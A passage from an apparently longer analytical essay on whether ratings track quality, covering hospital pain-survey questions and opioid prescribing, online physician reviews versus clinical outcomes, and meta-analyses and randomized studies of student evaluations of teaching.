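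A more convincing study would compare prescribing at HVBP hospitals and at similar hospitals outside the programme in the same states, so that state laws and the national decline affected both groups. If the payments had been raising prescribing, it should have fallen faster at the HVBP hospitals after the payments ended. The difference would probably be small, because little money was involved. In 2020 Mazurenko and colleagues still listed the effect of the new questions on prescribing as a subject for future research.

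### The patients' objection

Some people who treat or represent patients with pain opposed the change from the start. A coalition of pain medicine societies asked CMS to keep the old questions until it had better ones, and other advocates said the change would hurt patients, according to McKnight's. The U.S. Pain Foundation, a patients' group, complained that CMS had given in to political pressure from members of Congress and doctors' organisations despite admitting it lacked evidence.

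The objection became stronger after 2019, because the survey had stopped asking about pain and so no longer produced pain scores. In 2016 CMS had defended its decision partly by saying it would keep publishing those scores, which it called "the only source of nationally comparable data on pain management". The scores had also allowed comparisons between groups of patients, some of whom may get worse pain treatment than others.

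Hospitals have been under heavy pressure to prescribe fewer opioids, and some could cut back too much, leaving patients in pain that a safe prescription could have relieved. The Joint Commission's standards were supposed to fix that problem. Prescription records would show fewer opioids, which would look like success, and the hospital's overall rating might barely change. The old survey questions were an imperfect guide to undertreated pain, but they would at least have revealed a steady fall in the share of a hospital's patients who said their pain was well controlled.

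CMS could have kept the questions for research without publishing individual hospitals' results or tying payment to them. This would have removed most of the pressure on doctors and preserved the national data. Instead, CMS dropped the questions out of concern that they might be encouraging opioid overprescribing, and so stopped collecting data that could have revealed undertreated pain.

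## Online doctor ratings: self-selected raters and clinical results

HCAHPS is sent to a random sample of a hospital's patients, so an angry patient is no more likely to get the questionnaire than a satisfied one. Ratings on review sites such as Yelp and RateMDs are self-selected, because people decide for themselves whether to rate a doctor. Some sites let people rate doctors they have never met. Patients can ignore an HCAHPS questionnaire too, but CMS at least knows who was sent one.

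Online ratings also reward doctors differently. A good Yelp rating may bring a doctor new patients, though nobody pays a bonus for it. For an individual doctor, new patients could be a stronger incentive than a hospital-wide payment like HVBP's.

Zocdoc, a website for booking appointments, falls in between. It emails people after their appointments to ask for a rating and publishes ratings only from those who attended.

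### What eight reviews can tell a patient

Most doctors have only a few reviews. Chen (2018), in *User-Generated Physician Ratings*, matched 36,787 doctors on Yelp to a national directory of physicians and found that they averaged 5.3 reviews each.

Suppose a doctor has eight reviews, seven with five stars and one with one star. The average is 36 ÷ 8, or 4.5, and without the one-star review it would be 5. The doctor needs eight more five-star reviews in a row to reach 4.75, which a site that rounds to the nearest half-star would show as five stars.

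Half a star is a big drop because ratings on many sites cluster near the maximum. *Examining the Role of Physician Characteristics in Web-Based Verified Primary Care Physician Reviews* (Sehgal, Rader and Brownstein, 2024) covers the Zocdoc ratings of 1,455 primary care doctors. The median was 4.82, and the middle half of the doctors fell between 4.67 and 4.93. One angry patient in eight can therefore move a doctor from the top of the list to the bottom quarter.

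Luck alone could produce many of the differences between doctors' ratings. *The Impact of 1-Star Physician Ratings on New Patient Volume* (2023) covers about 11,000 reviews of doctors at a large practice in New York and New Jersey, of which 81.3% gave five stars and 6.7% gave one. If all doctors were equally good, and each reviewer had a 6.7% chance of giving one star and otherwise gave five, then among doctors with eight reviews, 57% would average 5 stars, 33% would average 4.5 and 10% would average 4 or less.

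More reviews even out this kind of luck, but they don't correct for self-selection. Suppose a doctor has 700 pleased patients, 1% of whom write a review, and 20 angry patients, 5% of whom do. The doctor gets the same seven five-star reviews and one one-star review, which average 4.5, although ratings from all 720 patients would average 4.89. With ten times as many patients in each group, the doctor would have 80 reviews and still average 4.5. If the receptionist then tripled the share of pleased patients who write reviews, the average would rise to 4.82 with no change in the care.

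The averages on different sites fit this account. Doctors in Chen's Yelp sample averaged only 3.62 stars, and most Yelp reviewers give either five stars or one. Zocdoc prompts patients to leave a review, which probably brings in more of the mildly satisfied, although the two sites may also list different kinds of doctors. (Star inflation on commercial platforms has other causes as well, which belong with customer surveys.)

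Fake reviews also have more effect when a doctor has few reviews. One fake one-star review lowers the average rating of a doctor with seven genuine five-star reviews by half a star, but would lower that of a doctor with 399 by only a hundredth of a star. Zocdoc's rule keeps out people who never had an appointment. Yelp displays reviews only from people who have reviewed several businesses, so a faker has to write several reviews, though software that writes plausible ones makes this much easier.

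### Ratings and clinical results

Heart surgery allows an unusually direct test because five US states publish each surgeon's death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Okike, Peter-Bibb and colleagues searched review sites for all 614 surgeons whose rates were published and found ratings for 590 (*Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care*, 2016). The searchers didn't know the surgeons' death rates.

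The correlation between a surgeon's average rating and the death rate within 30 days of a bypass operation was −0.06. Better-rated surgeons tended to have slightly lower death rates, but chance could easily account for that. The quarter of surgeons with the lowest death rates and the quarter with the highest both averaged 4.4 stars.

However, both measures were noisy. The median surgeon had four reviews, and deaths after bypass surgery are rare. At the average risk of 1.68%, a surgeon who performs 100 operations has an 18% chance of losing no patients and a 9% chance of losing four or more, through luck alone. Noise in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero. The study is therefore good evidence that patients can't use star ratings to find a safer heart surgeon, but weaker evidence that patients' opinions are unrelated to surgical skill.

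Other comparisons also found little relation between patient ratings and measures of doctors' quality. *A Changing Landscape of Physician Quality Reporting* (Gao, McCullough and colleagues, 2012) examined ratings on RateMDs and, according to Okike and colleagues, found no correlation with malpractice claims. *Online physician ratings fail to predict actual performance* (Daskivich and colleagues, 2018) based the conclusion in its title on measures of quality, value and peer review. *The Validity of Online Patient Ratings of Physicians* (McGrath, Priestley and colleagues, 2018) compared 1,142 doctors whom other physicians had chosen for a list of "America's Top Doctors" with some 40,000 who weren't on it. The two groups had similar patient ratings overall, though they differed in four specialties, including family medicine and paediatrics. A place on such a list may reflect reputation more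 than results.

However, Chen cites several earlier studies that found a positive correlation between ratings and medical quality. These were mostly regional and covered large specialist providers. One of them, *Can We Trust Online Physician Ratings?*, also studied heart surgeons, in Florida.

Chen's own study is much larger. He compared doctors' Yelp ratings in June 2017 with their qualifications and with their patients' Medicare records from 2008 to 2015. The table shows the differences associated with one extra star for primary care doctors.

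| Measure | Average | Difference per extra star |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor has passed the specialty board's exam | 73% | 3.0 points higher |
| Eligible woman gets a mammogram | 67% | 0.6 points higher |
| Patient with diabetes gets an eye exam | 52% | 0.2 points higher |
| Patient has a preventable hospital admission in a year | 4% | 0.09 points lower |

All four differences favour the better-rated doctors and none is likely to be due to chance, but they are very small. About 160 eligible women would have to switch to a doctor with one more star for one more of them to get a mammogram, and more than 1,100 patients would have to switch to avoid one preventable admission a year. *How Online Reviews Influence Doctor Selection*, Chen and Lee's summary of the version they later published in the *Journal of Marketing*, describes reviews as "highly correlated" with clinical quality, which is a stronger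 claim than the 2018 figures support.

Healthier patients may also choose better-rated doctors, which would make those doctors look better than they are. Chen reduced this problem by adjusting for patients' age, sex, race and earlier health. Many of the doctors also had no ratings when they gave the care he studied, so their patients couldn't have chosen them by rating.

These results are compatible with the finding on heart surgeons. With three million yearly patient records, Chen could detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, which would be too small to detect among 614 surgeons. Patients can also judge whether a family doctor is organised and attentive more easily than they can judge an operation performed while they were under anaesthetic. Chen hired people to classify a sample of Yelp reviews. Of the reviews on which two readers agreed, 81% described service, such as friendliness,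 and 44% described clinical matters, such as diagnosis or treatment.

### Using lenient reviewers to measure the effect on demand

Doctors with good ratings may attract more patients because of the ratings, or because they have just hired more staff and smartened up the office, which also improves the ratings. To isolate the effect of the ratings, Chen used an instrumental variable, something that shifts a doctor's rating but should not otherwise affect the number of patients. His instrument was how generously the doctor's reviewers rated other businesses, mostly restaurants.

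1. For each person who reviewed a doctor, Chen averaged the stars that person had given to other businesses.
2. He averaged these figures over all the doctor's reviewers, to get a leniency score for the doctor.
3. He checked that leniency affects ratings. A doctor whose reviewers were one star more generous elsewhere had a rating 0.57 stars higher.
4. He then compared how patient numbers changed for doctors with lenient and harsh reviewers, and divided the difference by 0.57 to get the effect of one full star.

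For example, suppose two doctors are equally good, but one's reviewers give restaurants 4.5 stars on average and the other's give them 3.5. The first doctor's rating will be about 0.57 stars higher. If that doctor's practice then grows by 0.7% more than the other's, a full star adds 0.7 ÷ 0.57, or about 1.2%.

That is roughly what Chen found. One extra star increased a doctor's number of Medicare patients by 1.2% and Medicare revenue by 1.9%.

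The method fails if lenient reviewers differ in some other way that affects patient numbers, for instance if cheerful people tend to choose practices that are already growing. Chen found no sign of this. Before their first ratings, doctors who later got lenient reviewers were gaining patients no faster than those who later got harsh ones, and leniency was unrelated to doctors' qualifications. He got similar results when he measured leniency by how far a reviewer's ratings departed from each business's average, which avoids mistaking people who go to better restaurants for lenient reviewers.

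Reviewers' leniency towards restaurants isn't evidence of a doctor's quality, but it brought doctors patients. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ratings affect demand, but not that they are valid. Chen bases the case for validity on the separate comparison with clinical measures.

### Where the patients go, and who waits

*Correlation of Online Physician Rating Subscores and Association With Overall Satisfaction* cites a survey of 1,000 surgical patients at the Mayo Clinic, in which 75% said they would choose a doctor based on ratings alone and 88% said they would avoid one on that basis.

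Patients' responses to ratings vary a lot between settings. In the New York and New Jersey practice, new appointments fell by 2.3 to 2.6%, or less than one patient a week, after a one-star review, and the effect lasted at least 16 weeks. Chen's estimate is small partly because most of a doctor's patients in any year are existing ones, who don't need Yelp. He roughly calculates that if a tenth of new elderly patients check Yelp, an extra star must raise demand among those who do by about 38%.

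The response is much larger where everyone who books sees the stars. Kaye, Luca and Vats (2024), in *Differential Impacts of Online Ratings in the Market for Medical Services*, used the fact that Zocdoc in 2016–17 rounded ratings to the nearest half-star. A doctor with an average of 4.74 appeared with 4.5 stars and one with 4.75 appeared with 5, although patients had rated them almost identically. In this preliminary draft, bookings roughly doubled across that threshold. (An earlier version by two of the researchers put the effect of half a star at 10%.)

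The doubling probably overstates how many patients a doctor gains. Kaye and colleagues inferred bookings from slots that disappeared at least three days ahead, and found that doctors with four stars or more eventually filled most of their appointments. The lower-rated doctors in this group filled theirs later, once slots with the top-rated doctors were scarce.

Chartock (2022), in *Quality Disclosure, Demand, and Congestion*, applied the same rounding method to a health system with nearly 1,500 employed doctors. The system had collected ratings long before it published them, so he could check whether doctors on either side of a rounding threshold already differed. After publication, family doctors whose displayed rating was one step higher got about three more new patients a month, an increase of 54%. These ratings came from randomly sent surveys, so they don't have the selection problem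 of open review sites. Publication also moved patients towards doctors who more often provided recommended vaccinations and screening.

But popular doctors have limited hours, and patients in this system paid the same whichever family doctor they saw. New patients waited 30.5% longer for a doctor rated one step higher. Existing patients of highly rated doctors also waited longer, without any benefit. Doctors who can't fit in more patients also have less incentive to please, since they gain little from a higher rating.

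### Whether ratings changed what doctors did

Competition for patients could change how doctors practise, for better or worse. Chen tested this by comparing primary care doctors who got their first Yelp rating between 2009 and 2015 with doctors who got theirs in 2016 or 2017. He followed only patients who had been seeing the doctor beforehand, so that new patients couldn't distort the results.

After a doctor's first rating, spending on outpatient care rose by $9 per visit, or 1%, relative to the comparison group, including an extra $2 on laboratory tests and scans. Opioid spending, emergency visits and patients' health showed no clear change. Chen calls the evidence suggestive because it depends on the assumption that the timing of the first rating was unrelated to how the doctor was practising. Doctors may have ordered the extra tests to please patients, but the study can't establish whether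 the patients needed them.

A stronger response appeared at the University of Utah's health system, which began publishing patients' ratings on its doctors' web pages in December 2012. *Disclosing Physician Ratings* (Eyring, 2020) compared 295 doctors whose ratings were published with 93 who had too few ratings to qualify. The health system emailed a survey after every visit, so the raters weren't self-selected in the way Yelp's are, but the main reward for high ratings was still more visits. Doctors with above-median ratings gained 2.4 visits a week. For a typical doctor in this group, Eyring estimates that the extra work would raise pay by about 12% if half of that pay depended on volume.

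Publishing the ratings led doctors to spend about 4.3 more minutes with each patient, roughly a quarter more than before. Some delegated clerical work, and others installed lights or timers to show when a patient was waiting. Their ratings rose by about 0.15 stars, enough to move a doctor from the middle of the earlier distribution to the 91st percentile.

Care seems to have improved as well. Eyring counted lapses such as hospital-acquired infections, omitted medicines and returns to the emergency department. Publishing the ratings reduced these by about 1.5 per 100 procedures, from around 4, though the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.8. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, *k* was negative here, because time with patients helped both the rating and the care. But the extra time accounted for only about a fifth of the reduction. The comparison group is also a concern, because its doctors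 saw about 9 patients a week, compared with 39 for most of the doctors with published ratings, and many of them spent more time on research and teaching.

Care improved, but the ratings became a poorer guide to it. After publication, new ratings clustered more tightly around each doctor's earlier average and responded less to changes in the number of lapses. Eyring attributes this to herding, in which patients see the published score and give a similar one. Doctors may have expected herding, since their performance improved most around the time of the announcement, when a good first impression would have mattered most. The improvement was especially large among doctors whose web pages had many visitors.

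## Do students learn more from teachers they rate highly? The meta-analyses

Teachers' results are easier to compare fairly than those of doctors, whose patients arrive with different illnesses. Many universities teach a large course in parallel groups, with a different teacher for each group and the same exam for everyone. Since the 1940s researchers have used such courses to test whether students learn more from teachers who do well in student evaluations of teaching (SET). For decades most reviewers thought they did. More recent analyses, largely of the same studies, put the relationship much closer to zero.

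### The multisection study

Researchers dispute the validity coefficient, the correlation between a teacher's average rating and the average learning of the class. Each class counts as one observation, however many students it has, so a course with 1,000 students in ten classes yields only ten data points.

Correlating ratings with grades across a whole university would not work, because, as *Students Evaluation of Teaching* notes, different courses use different criteria. A multisection study keeps the course the same. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, describe the ideal version:

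1. A course has many groups, called sections, that follow the same outline.
2. The university assigns students to sections at random.
3. Each section has a different teacher.
4. All students rate their teachers at the same time, before the final exam.
5. All students take the same exam, and the researcher correlates the sections' average ratings with their average scores.

This controls for the subject, the syllabus and the difficulty of the exam. It controls for differences between the students in each section only if step 2 happens, which is rare. If the strongest students find out which teachers are popular and sign up early, those teachers' sections will do better even if the teachers are no better than the rest. Some researchers deal with this by predicting each student's exam score from earlier results, then averaging the differences between actual and predicted scores in each section.

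### From 0.43 to almost nothing

Cohen's *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement* (1981) was the first meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of how student ratings relate to exam results. It covered 41 studies of 68 courses. The average correlation with exam results was 0.43 for ratings of the instructor and 0.47 for ratings of the course, and Cohen concluded that there was "strong support" for the ratings' validity.

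The correlations were larger when students knew their final grades before rating the teacher, so some of the association may have come from students rewarding teachers for good grades. But the correlations were also larger when an outsider marked the exams, which is evidence against the explanation that teachers produced the link by marking their own students generously.

In 1989 Kenneth Feldman reanalysed Cohen's collection using 31 more specific kinds of rating. The highest correlation with student learning was 0.57, for ratings of preparation and organisation. Reviews and handbooks for new lecturers repeated these results as established fact.

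Dennis Clayson reached a different conclusion in his 2009 meta-analysis. The average correlation between ratings and learning was 0.33 when every study counted equally, but only 0.13, and not statistically significant, when studies with more sections counted for more. However, one of his 42 studies was Cohen's entire meta-analysis, entered as if it were a single course with 35 sections. Uttl and colleagues, who spotted this, call the 0.13 meaningless.

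They also went back to Cohen's data. Cohen had given each study the same weight, so a course with five sections counted as much as one with 75. The published article didn't list the individual results, so Uttl and colleagues got the correlations from a microfilm of Cohen's doctoral dissertation and looked up the number of sections in the original papers. Their own search then found 97 multisection studies in 51 articles.

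The table gives their estimates for ratings of the instructor, with 95% intervals. Small studies tend to report larger correlations, and the last column corrects for this by estimating what an infinitely large study would have found.

| Studies pooled | Weighted average | After small-study correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's collection | 0.38 (0.30 to 0.44) | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.42) |
| Clayson's collection | 0.29 (0.16 to 0.41) | 0.06 (−0.06 to 0.17) |
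| All 97 studies | 0.23 (0.16 to 0.31) | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) |
| The 34 that adjusted for prior ability | 0.16 (−0.02 to 0.32) | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.07) |
| The same, without two outliers | 0.20 (0.06 to 0.34) | −0.05 (−0.17 to 0.07) |

Uttl and colleagues conclude that students don't learn more from highly rated teachers, and their abstract reports "no significant correlations". Their table doesn't support a claim that strong, because the corrected correlations for Cohen's collection and for all 97 studies are both significantly different from zero. The claim of no relationship depends on the 34 studies that adjusted for prior ability.

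There are good reasons to prefer the adjusted studies. When Uttl and colleagues compared the two groups, the adjusted studies had an average correlation of 0.12 and the unadjusted ones 0.30, as one would expect if able students tend to end up with popular teachers. But the adjusted studies still show a positive correlation before the small-study correction, and it becomes statistically significant if two small studies with extreme negative results (−0.94 and −0.75) are left out. So whether the adjusted studies show a relationship depends largely on whether the correction is right.

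### Why small studies mislead

Suppose a study with ten sections finds a correlation of 0.43. To get a 95% confidence interval, statisticians first convert the correlation *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)), which here is 0.46. The standard error of *z* is 1 ÷ √(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of sections, so it is 1 ÷ √7, or 0.38. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of *z*, from −0.28 to 1.20, which converts back to correlations from −0.27 to 0.83. The result is compatible with a very strong positive relationship, no relationship, or a modest negative one. With 100 sections, the interval would run from 0.26 to 0.58.

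Of the 97 studies, 40 had ten sections or fewer, and the median study had 12. In 1953, A. W. Bendig published two studies of introductory psychology courses with five sections each. The correlation between ratings and learning was 0.89 in one study and −0.80 in the other.

Errors like these would average out if researchers published everything, but not if striking results in the expected direction are more likely to be published. With ten sections, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant. Imagine 1,000 such studies of ratings that have no relationship with learning. By chance, about 25 will find a significant positive correlation, averaging 0.71. If journals publish all 25 but only one in 20 of the rest, a reviewer who pools the published studies will get an average of 0.23. With 100 sections per study, the same selection would produce an average below 0.1, because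 chance correlations are smaller in larger studies.

The published studies follow this pattern. The 17 with at least 30 sections average 0.10.

However, the pattern would also appear if the large studies differed from the small ones in some other way, and they do. Nearly two fifths of the sections in the 34 adjusted studies come from a single 2007 paper on economics courses, by Weinberg and Hashimoto. If ratings are a worse guide to learning in economics than in other subjects, the correction would wrongly treat that difference as publication bias. Journals also published some unfavourable results, such as −0.94. Cohen's 0.43 is almost certainly too high, but I would not replace it with exactly zero, because the evidence fits a correlation anywhere from zero to about 0.2.

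### Who carried out the studies

Uttl, Cnudde and White (2019), in *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching*, checked whether the researchers behind the 97 studies had conflicts of interest. The researchers seldom declared these in their papers, so two coders searched their CVs and other publications, then classified each study by its most serious conflict.

| Most serious conflict | Studies | Average correlation |
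|---|---|---|
| Worked for or owned an organisation selling SET questionnaires | 15 | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.70) |
| Administrator responsible for evaluating teachers | 24 | 0.33 (0.21 to 0.45) |
| Worked in a teaching-evaluation unit | 12 | 0.25 (0.03 to 0.44) |
| Wrote a widely used questionnaire | 3 | 0.15 (−0.16 to 0.43) |
| None found | 43 | 0.06 (−0.04 to 0.16) |

The sellers' studies were also old and small. All 15 appeared before 1981, and more than half had eight sections or fewer. But age alone doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the 18 pre-1981 studies with no identified conflict of interest had an average correlation, weighted by size, of only about 0.12. Size isn't the whole explanation either, since the three largest of the sellers' studies found correlations of 0.38, 0.64 and 0.42.

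This doesn't show that anyone slanted the results. Companies that sell questionnaires may write better ones, whose ratings would track learning more closely. University teachers who study SET are usually rated by it themselves, which gives them an interest in the opposite result, and the coders didn't count that interest.

Across all the studies, the average correlation fell from 0.31 before 1981 to 0.06 afterwards. Universities were coming to rely on ratings in these decades, so the ratings could have become less valid as teachers began trying to raise them. The later studies were also larger, had fewer conflicts of interest and came mostly from business and economics departments, and any of these differences could have produced the fall. Nobody measured the same courses before and after the ratings began to count.

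Most work since 2019 supports the critics, but the size of the correlation remains unsettled. *Evaluating Student Evaluations of Teaching*, a review by Kreitzer and Sweet-Cushman (2021), describes the correlation between ratings and learning as low or absent. Gilbert and Gilbert (2025) drew the conclusion in their title, *Student evaluations of teaching do not reflect student learning*, from an observational study. *Student Evaluations of Teaching Fail to Predict Learning* (Sangwa and Nsabiyumva, 2025) reports a pooled correlation of 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.10) between ratings and students' subsequent performance in 89 studies. This preprint has not been peer reviewed, so it adds little weight for now.

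### Choosing the better of two teachers

Departments often have to choose between two candidates for a post or promotion. If ratings and learning both follow a bell curve, the chance that the higher-rated of two randomly chosen teachers also has the class that learns more is ½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π, where *r* is the correlation between ratings and learning and the arcsine is in radians.

| Correlation | Chance that the higher-rated teacher's class learns more | Share of the variance in learning that ratings account for |
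|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 64% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 4% |
| 0 | 50% | 0% |

Even with Cohen's correlation of 0.43, the department would choose wrongly about one time in three. With a correlation of 0.2, it would do only slightly better than by tossing a coin. The same error rates apply if a dean warns every teacher with a below-average rating. At 0.43, 36% of the teachers warned would have classes that learn more than average, and at 0.2, 44% would.

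Justin Esarey and Natalie Valdes, political scientists at Wake Forest University, made a similar point in an analysis described by Inside Higher Ed. They assumed that ratings were unbiased, highly reliable and moderately correlated with learning, and still found them a deeply flawed way to judge teachers. Much of the argument over whether the correlation is 0.43 or 0.2 therefore matters less for individual careers than for a university comparing averages over large groups of teachers.

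### The case for the ratings

One defence of ratings is that the studies cover a restricted range of teachers. If universities have already got rid of the worst lecturers, those who remain differ less, and the correlation among them will be lower than among teachers in general. Suppose the standard deviation of ratings were 1.5 times as large in the wider population as in the studies. The standard correction would then raise a correlation of 0.12 to about 0.18, but leave a correlation of zero unchanged. Besides, universities use ratings to compare the teachers they employ, so the uncorrected figure is often the relevant one.

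Another defence of ratings is that exams are unreliable. Random error in the exam averages weakens the observed correlation, which equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities (the share of each measure's variance that isn't noise). But to reduce a true correlation of 0.43 to 0.12, more than 90% of the variance in the exam averages would have to be noise, even if the ratings contained none. A reliable exam can still miss things that good teachers provide, such as a lasting interest in the subject, so it's fair to object to treating exam scores as the whole of learning. But that isn't evidence that ratings capture what exams miss.

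Defenders also say that badly designed questionnaires have damaged the reputation of good ones. ACUE, which sells training for university teachers, argues in *Student Evaluations of Teaching Best Practices* (2023) that colleges can't wait years for proper studies of their teaching, and that well-constructed surveys provide reliable information in the meantime. The multisection studies offer only weak evidence for asking about specific aspects of teaching instead of an overall verdict. After correction for small studies, Cohen's correlation for ratings of skill fell from 0.50 to 0.17, and Feldman's for preparation and organisation fell from 0.57 to 0.05; neither corrected correlation differs significantly from zero.

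TIE Online's *Students Evaluating Teachers* reports that ratings are also stable from year to year and agree with teachers' self-ratings and alumni ratings. Stability means that students are responding to something consistent about the teacher, which could equally be skill or charm. Alumni have hindsight, but their ratings also measure approval.

The case for student ratings is strongest when nobody claims that they measure learning. Students know whether a lecturer turned up, spoke audibly and returned their essays, and Uttl and colleagues accept that using ratings as private feedback for teachers is uncontroversial. Philip Abrami and Sylvia d'Apollonia argued that ratings also identify teachers who set standards neither too high nor too low for their students. Uttl and colleagues reply that students may prefer standards too low to prepare them for the next course, which would force teachers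 to choose between earning good ratings and preparing students well. Researchers can settle this by following students into later courses, but not by giving them a common exam at the end of the first.

### Subject, gender and grades

Ratings also depend on things that have little to do with how well someone teaches. Uttl and colleagues report that fewer than 10 of 340 psychology students were very interested in taking any of the statistics courses, while nearly half were very interested in abnormal psychology. They also report that teachers of quantitative courses get lower ratings, though some defenders of ratings speculate that those teachers are less effective. Kreitzer and Sweet-Cushman's review finds bias against women and teachers of colour. Ayllón, Lefgren and colleagues (2025), in *‘Sorting’ Out Gender Discrimination and Disadvantage*, found that students differ in how generously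 they rate women, and that female students tend to choose fields and courses with female teachers. The average female professor therefore has a more sympathetic audience than the student body as a whole, so a simple comparison of men's and women's ratings would understate the bias. Grades also correlate with ratings, at between 0.10 and 0.30 according to an estimate by Feldman quoted in a University of Oregon document, which could reflect either generous marking or real learning. Multisection studies hold the subject constant, so their correlations leave out the errors that arise when a university compares teachers of different subjects, such as statistics and history.

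## Teachers rated well now whose students do worse later

Students usually rate a course before they sit the exam, and long before they find out whether it prepared them for the next course. This is a case of delayed quality, where people rate something before they can see the outcome that matters. The common exams in the multisection studies don't solve this problem, because they also come at the end of the course.

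A few researchers have followed students into later courses. Two studies that used random assignment found that students of highly rated teachers did better in the current course and worse in later ones. In both studies, the negative link between ratings and later performance is weaker than commonly described, and neither tested whether rewarding teachers for high ratings made their teaching worse.

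### Value added and the follow-on course

Value added is how much better a teacher's students do than similar students with other teachers. Researchers estimate it by comparing students' actual results with predicted ones, as in the multisection studies that adjusted for prior ability.

Suppose two calculus teachers have students who are expected to average 75 in both calculus and next year's physics course. The first teacher drills the class on likely exam questions, and the students average 78 in calculus and 74 in physics. The second spends longer on why the methods work, and the students average 74 and 77. The first teacher's value added is +3 in the current course and −1 in the later one, while the second's is −1 and +2. A university that looked only at the calculus exam would promote the first teacher, even though the second prepared students better for physics.

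The follow-on course is a better test of teaching because the first teacher can't prepare students for its exam, and because students have to remember what they learned. The results are noisier, though, since other teachers and subjects also affect them. The test also works only if everyone takes the later course. Otherwise, a teacher who drives weak students out of the subject will seem effective because only the stronger students are measured.

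### Cadets at the US Air Force Academy

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used data from the US Air Force Academy, where cadets can't choose their teachers for compulsory courses. The registrar randomly assigns women to the sections of a course, then male recruited athletes, then everyone else, spreading each group evenly. Carrell and West checked this assignment by comparing the real sections with 10,000 randomly drawn ones, and found that students' ability differed between sections no more than it would by chance.

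The data cover 10,534 cadets between 2000 and 2007, with 421 teachers and 2,820 sections of about 20 cadets each. The ratings come from 237 sections of introductory calculus. All the calculus teachers followed the same syllabus and gave the same exam. Each teacher marked one exam question for all the cadets, and no teacher could set extra quizzes that counted towards the grade, so a generous marker had little chance to raise the grades of their own class.

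Every cadet then had to take courses that build on calculus, such as physics and aeronautics, even if they planned to specialise in the humanities. The registrar again assigned cadets to teachers at random.

A calculus teacher one standard deviation better than average raised a cadet's calculus result by 0.05 standard deviations, or about half a mark out of 100. Calculus teachers also affected results in the later courses by about the same amount. To look for signs of hidden sorting, the researchers tested whether teachers of the later courses appeared to affect the calculus results that cadets already had, and found no such effect.

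Higher-rated teachers tended to have higher current value added but lower later value added. Carrell and West ranked the calculus teachers by how effectively students thought each teacher had helped them learn. This ranking had a correlation of 0.36 with the ranking for current value added and −0.31 with the ranking for later value added. All six rating questions they report show the same reversal, although three of the negative results are significant only at the 10% level. If the measures follow bell curves, the higher-rated of two teachers has about a 62% chance of being better for the current exam, but only about a 40% chance of being better for later courses. One teacher ranked sixth in the ratings, seventh in current value added and last in later value added.

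Teachers with more than three years at the academy showed the reverse pattern. Their current value added was 0.79 standard deviations lower than that of newer colleagues, but their later value added was 0.66 standard deviations higher.

Carrell and West conclude in their abstract that teachers who excel at raising current achievement harm their students' later achievement. But their direct estimate of the correlation between the two is only slightly negative and not statistically significant, and its confidence interval includes every value from −1 to +1. The correlation between teachers' ranks on the two measures is much stronger, at −0.68, but those ranks come from a joint model in which a teacher's calculus results also influence the estimate for later courses. The model may have produced part of that correlation and part of the negative link between ratings and later achievement.

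The effect on students is also small. Teachers rated one point higher had later value added that was about 0.45 standard deviations lower. A standard deviation of teacher quality corresponds to only 0.05 standard deviations of student achievement, so the extra rating point goes with a loss of about 0.02 standard deviations, a fraction of a mark out of 100.

Carrell and West summarised the results across all subjects in their 2008 working paper and called ratings "poor predictors" of later achievement, which is a weaker claim than saying the two are negatively related. They chose to publish the calculus results because marking was most tightly controlled there. This is a good reason, but it means the best-known figures come from a single introductory course.

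### Students at Bocconi University

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found the same reversal at Bocconi University in Milan. According to their 2011 draft, the study followed 1,206 students who entered in 1998, took a fixed sequence of compulsory courses and were randomly assigned to a class for each one. The analysis covers 230 classes in 38 courses, including law and management as well as mathematics.

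At Bocconi, teachers of the same course followed the same syllabus, and students in the same degree programme sat the same exam. But most teachers marked their own class's papers, and a coordinator checked only for large discrepancies. Grades in a teacher's own course can therefore reflect lenient marking as well as learning.

For each class, Braga and colleagues calculated how well its students did in their other compulsory courses from that term onwards. They then subtracted what they could attribute to factors such as class size, the mix of students and the hour of the lectures, and to teachers' recorded characteristics, such as age and academic rank. They used the remainder as their measure of the teacher's effectiveness. Students had rated the teaching anonymously near the end of term, before the exam, and the number of questionnaires was about 80% of enrolment.

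More effective teachers got lower ratings for overall quality, clarity and ability to generate interest. Teachers whose classes got high grades in the current course got higher ratings on all three.

According to the draft, a one-standard-deviation increase in a teacher's effectiveness lowers their rating by half a standard deviation, enough to move a teacher with a median rating down to the 31st percentile. If so, effectiveness would account for about a quarter of the variation in ratings. But the results table puts its share at 1.9%, which implies a correlation of only about −0.14, so the drop to the 31st percentile is hard to believe.

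Braga and colleagues also revised their estimates before publication. The average gap between a course's best and worst teachers, measured by their effect on students' later grades, grew from 23% to 43% of a standard deviation, so the exact sizes in the draft are provisional. In the published version, more effective teachers still tend to get lower ratings.

| | Carrell and West | Braga and colleagues |
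|---|---|---|
| Students | 10,534 | 1,206 |
| Classes with ratings | 237 | 230 |
| Who marked the current exam | All the course's teachers, one question each | Mostly the students' own teacher |
| Correlation of ratings with current results | 0.36 | about 0.28 |
| Correlation of ratings with later results | −0.31 | about −0.14 |

(The figures for Carrell and West are rank correlations. Those for Braga and colleagues are the square roots of the shares of variance in the 2011 draft, so the columns are only roughly comparable.)

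### Which students mark down effective teachers

Braga and colleagues explain the negative relationship with a model in which students rate a course by how much they got out of it, minus the effort it took. Teachers divide their time between real teaching, which pays off only if students work, and teaching to the test, which gives everyone the same grade with no effort. If *μ* is the share of real teaching, a student's grade is

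grade = *μ* × *h*(*e*) + (1 − *μ*) × *x*

where *e* is the student's effort, *h*(*e*) is the grade that this effort earns under real teaching, and *x* is the flat grade from test preparation. The cost of effort is *e*² ÷ 2*η*, where *η* is the student's ability, so studying is harder for weaker students. A little more real teaching makes a student happier only if *h*(*e*) is greater than *x*, which is true of students above a certain ability and false of those below it.

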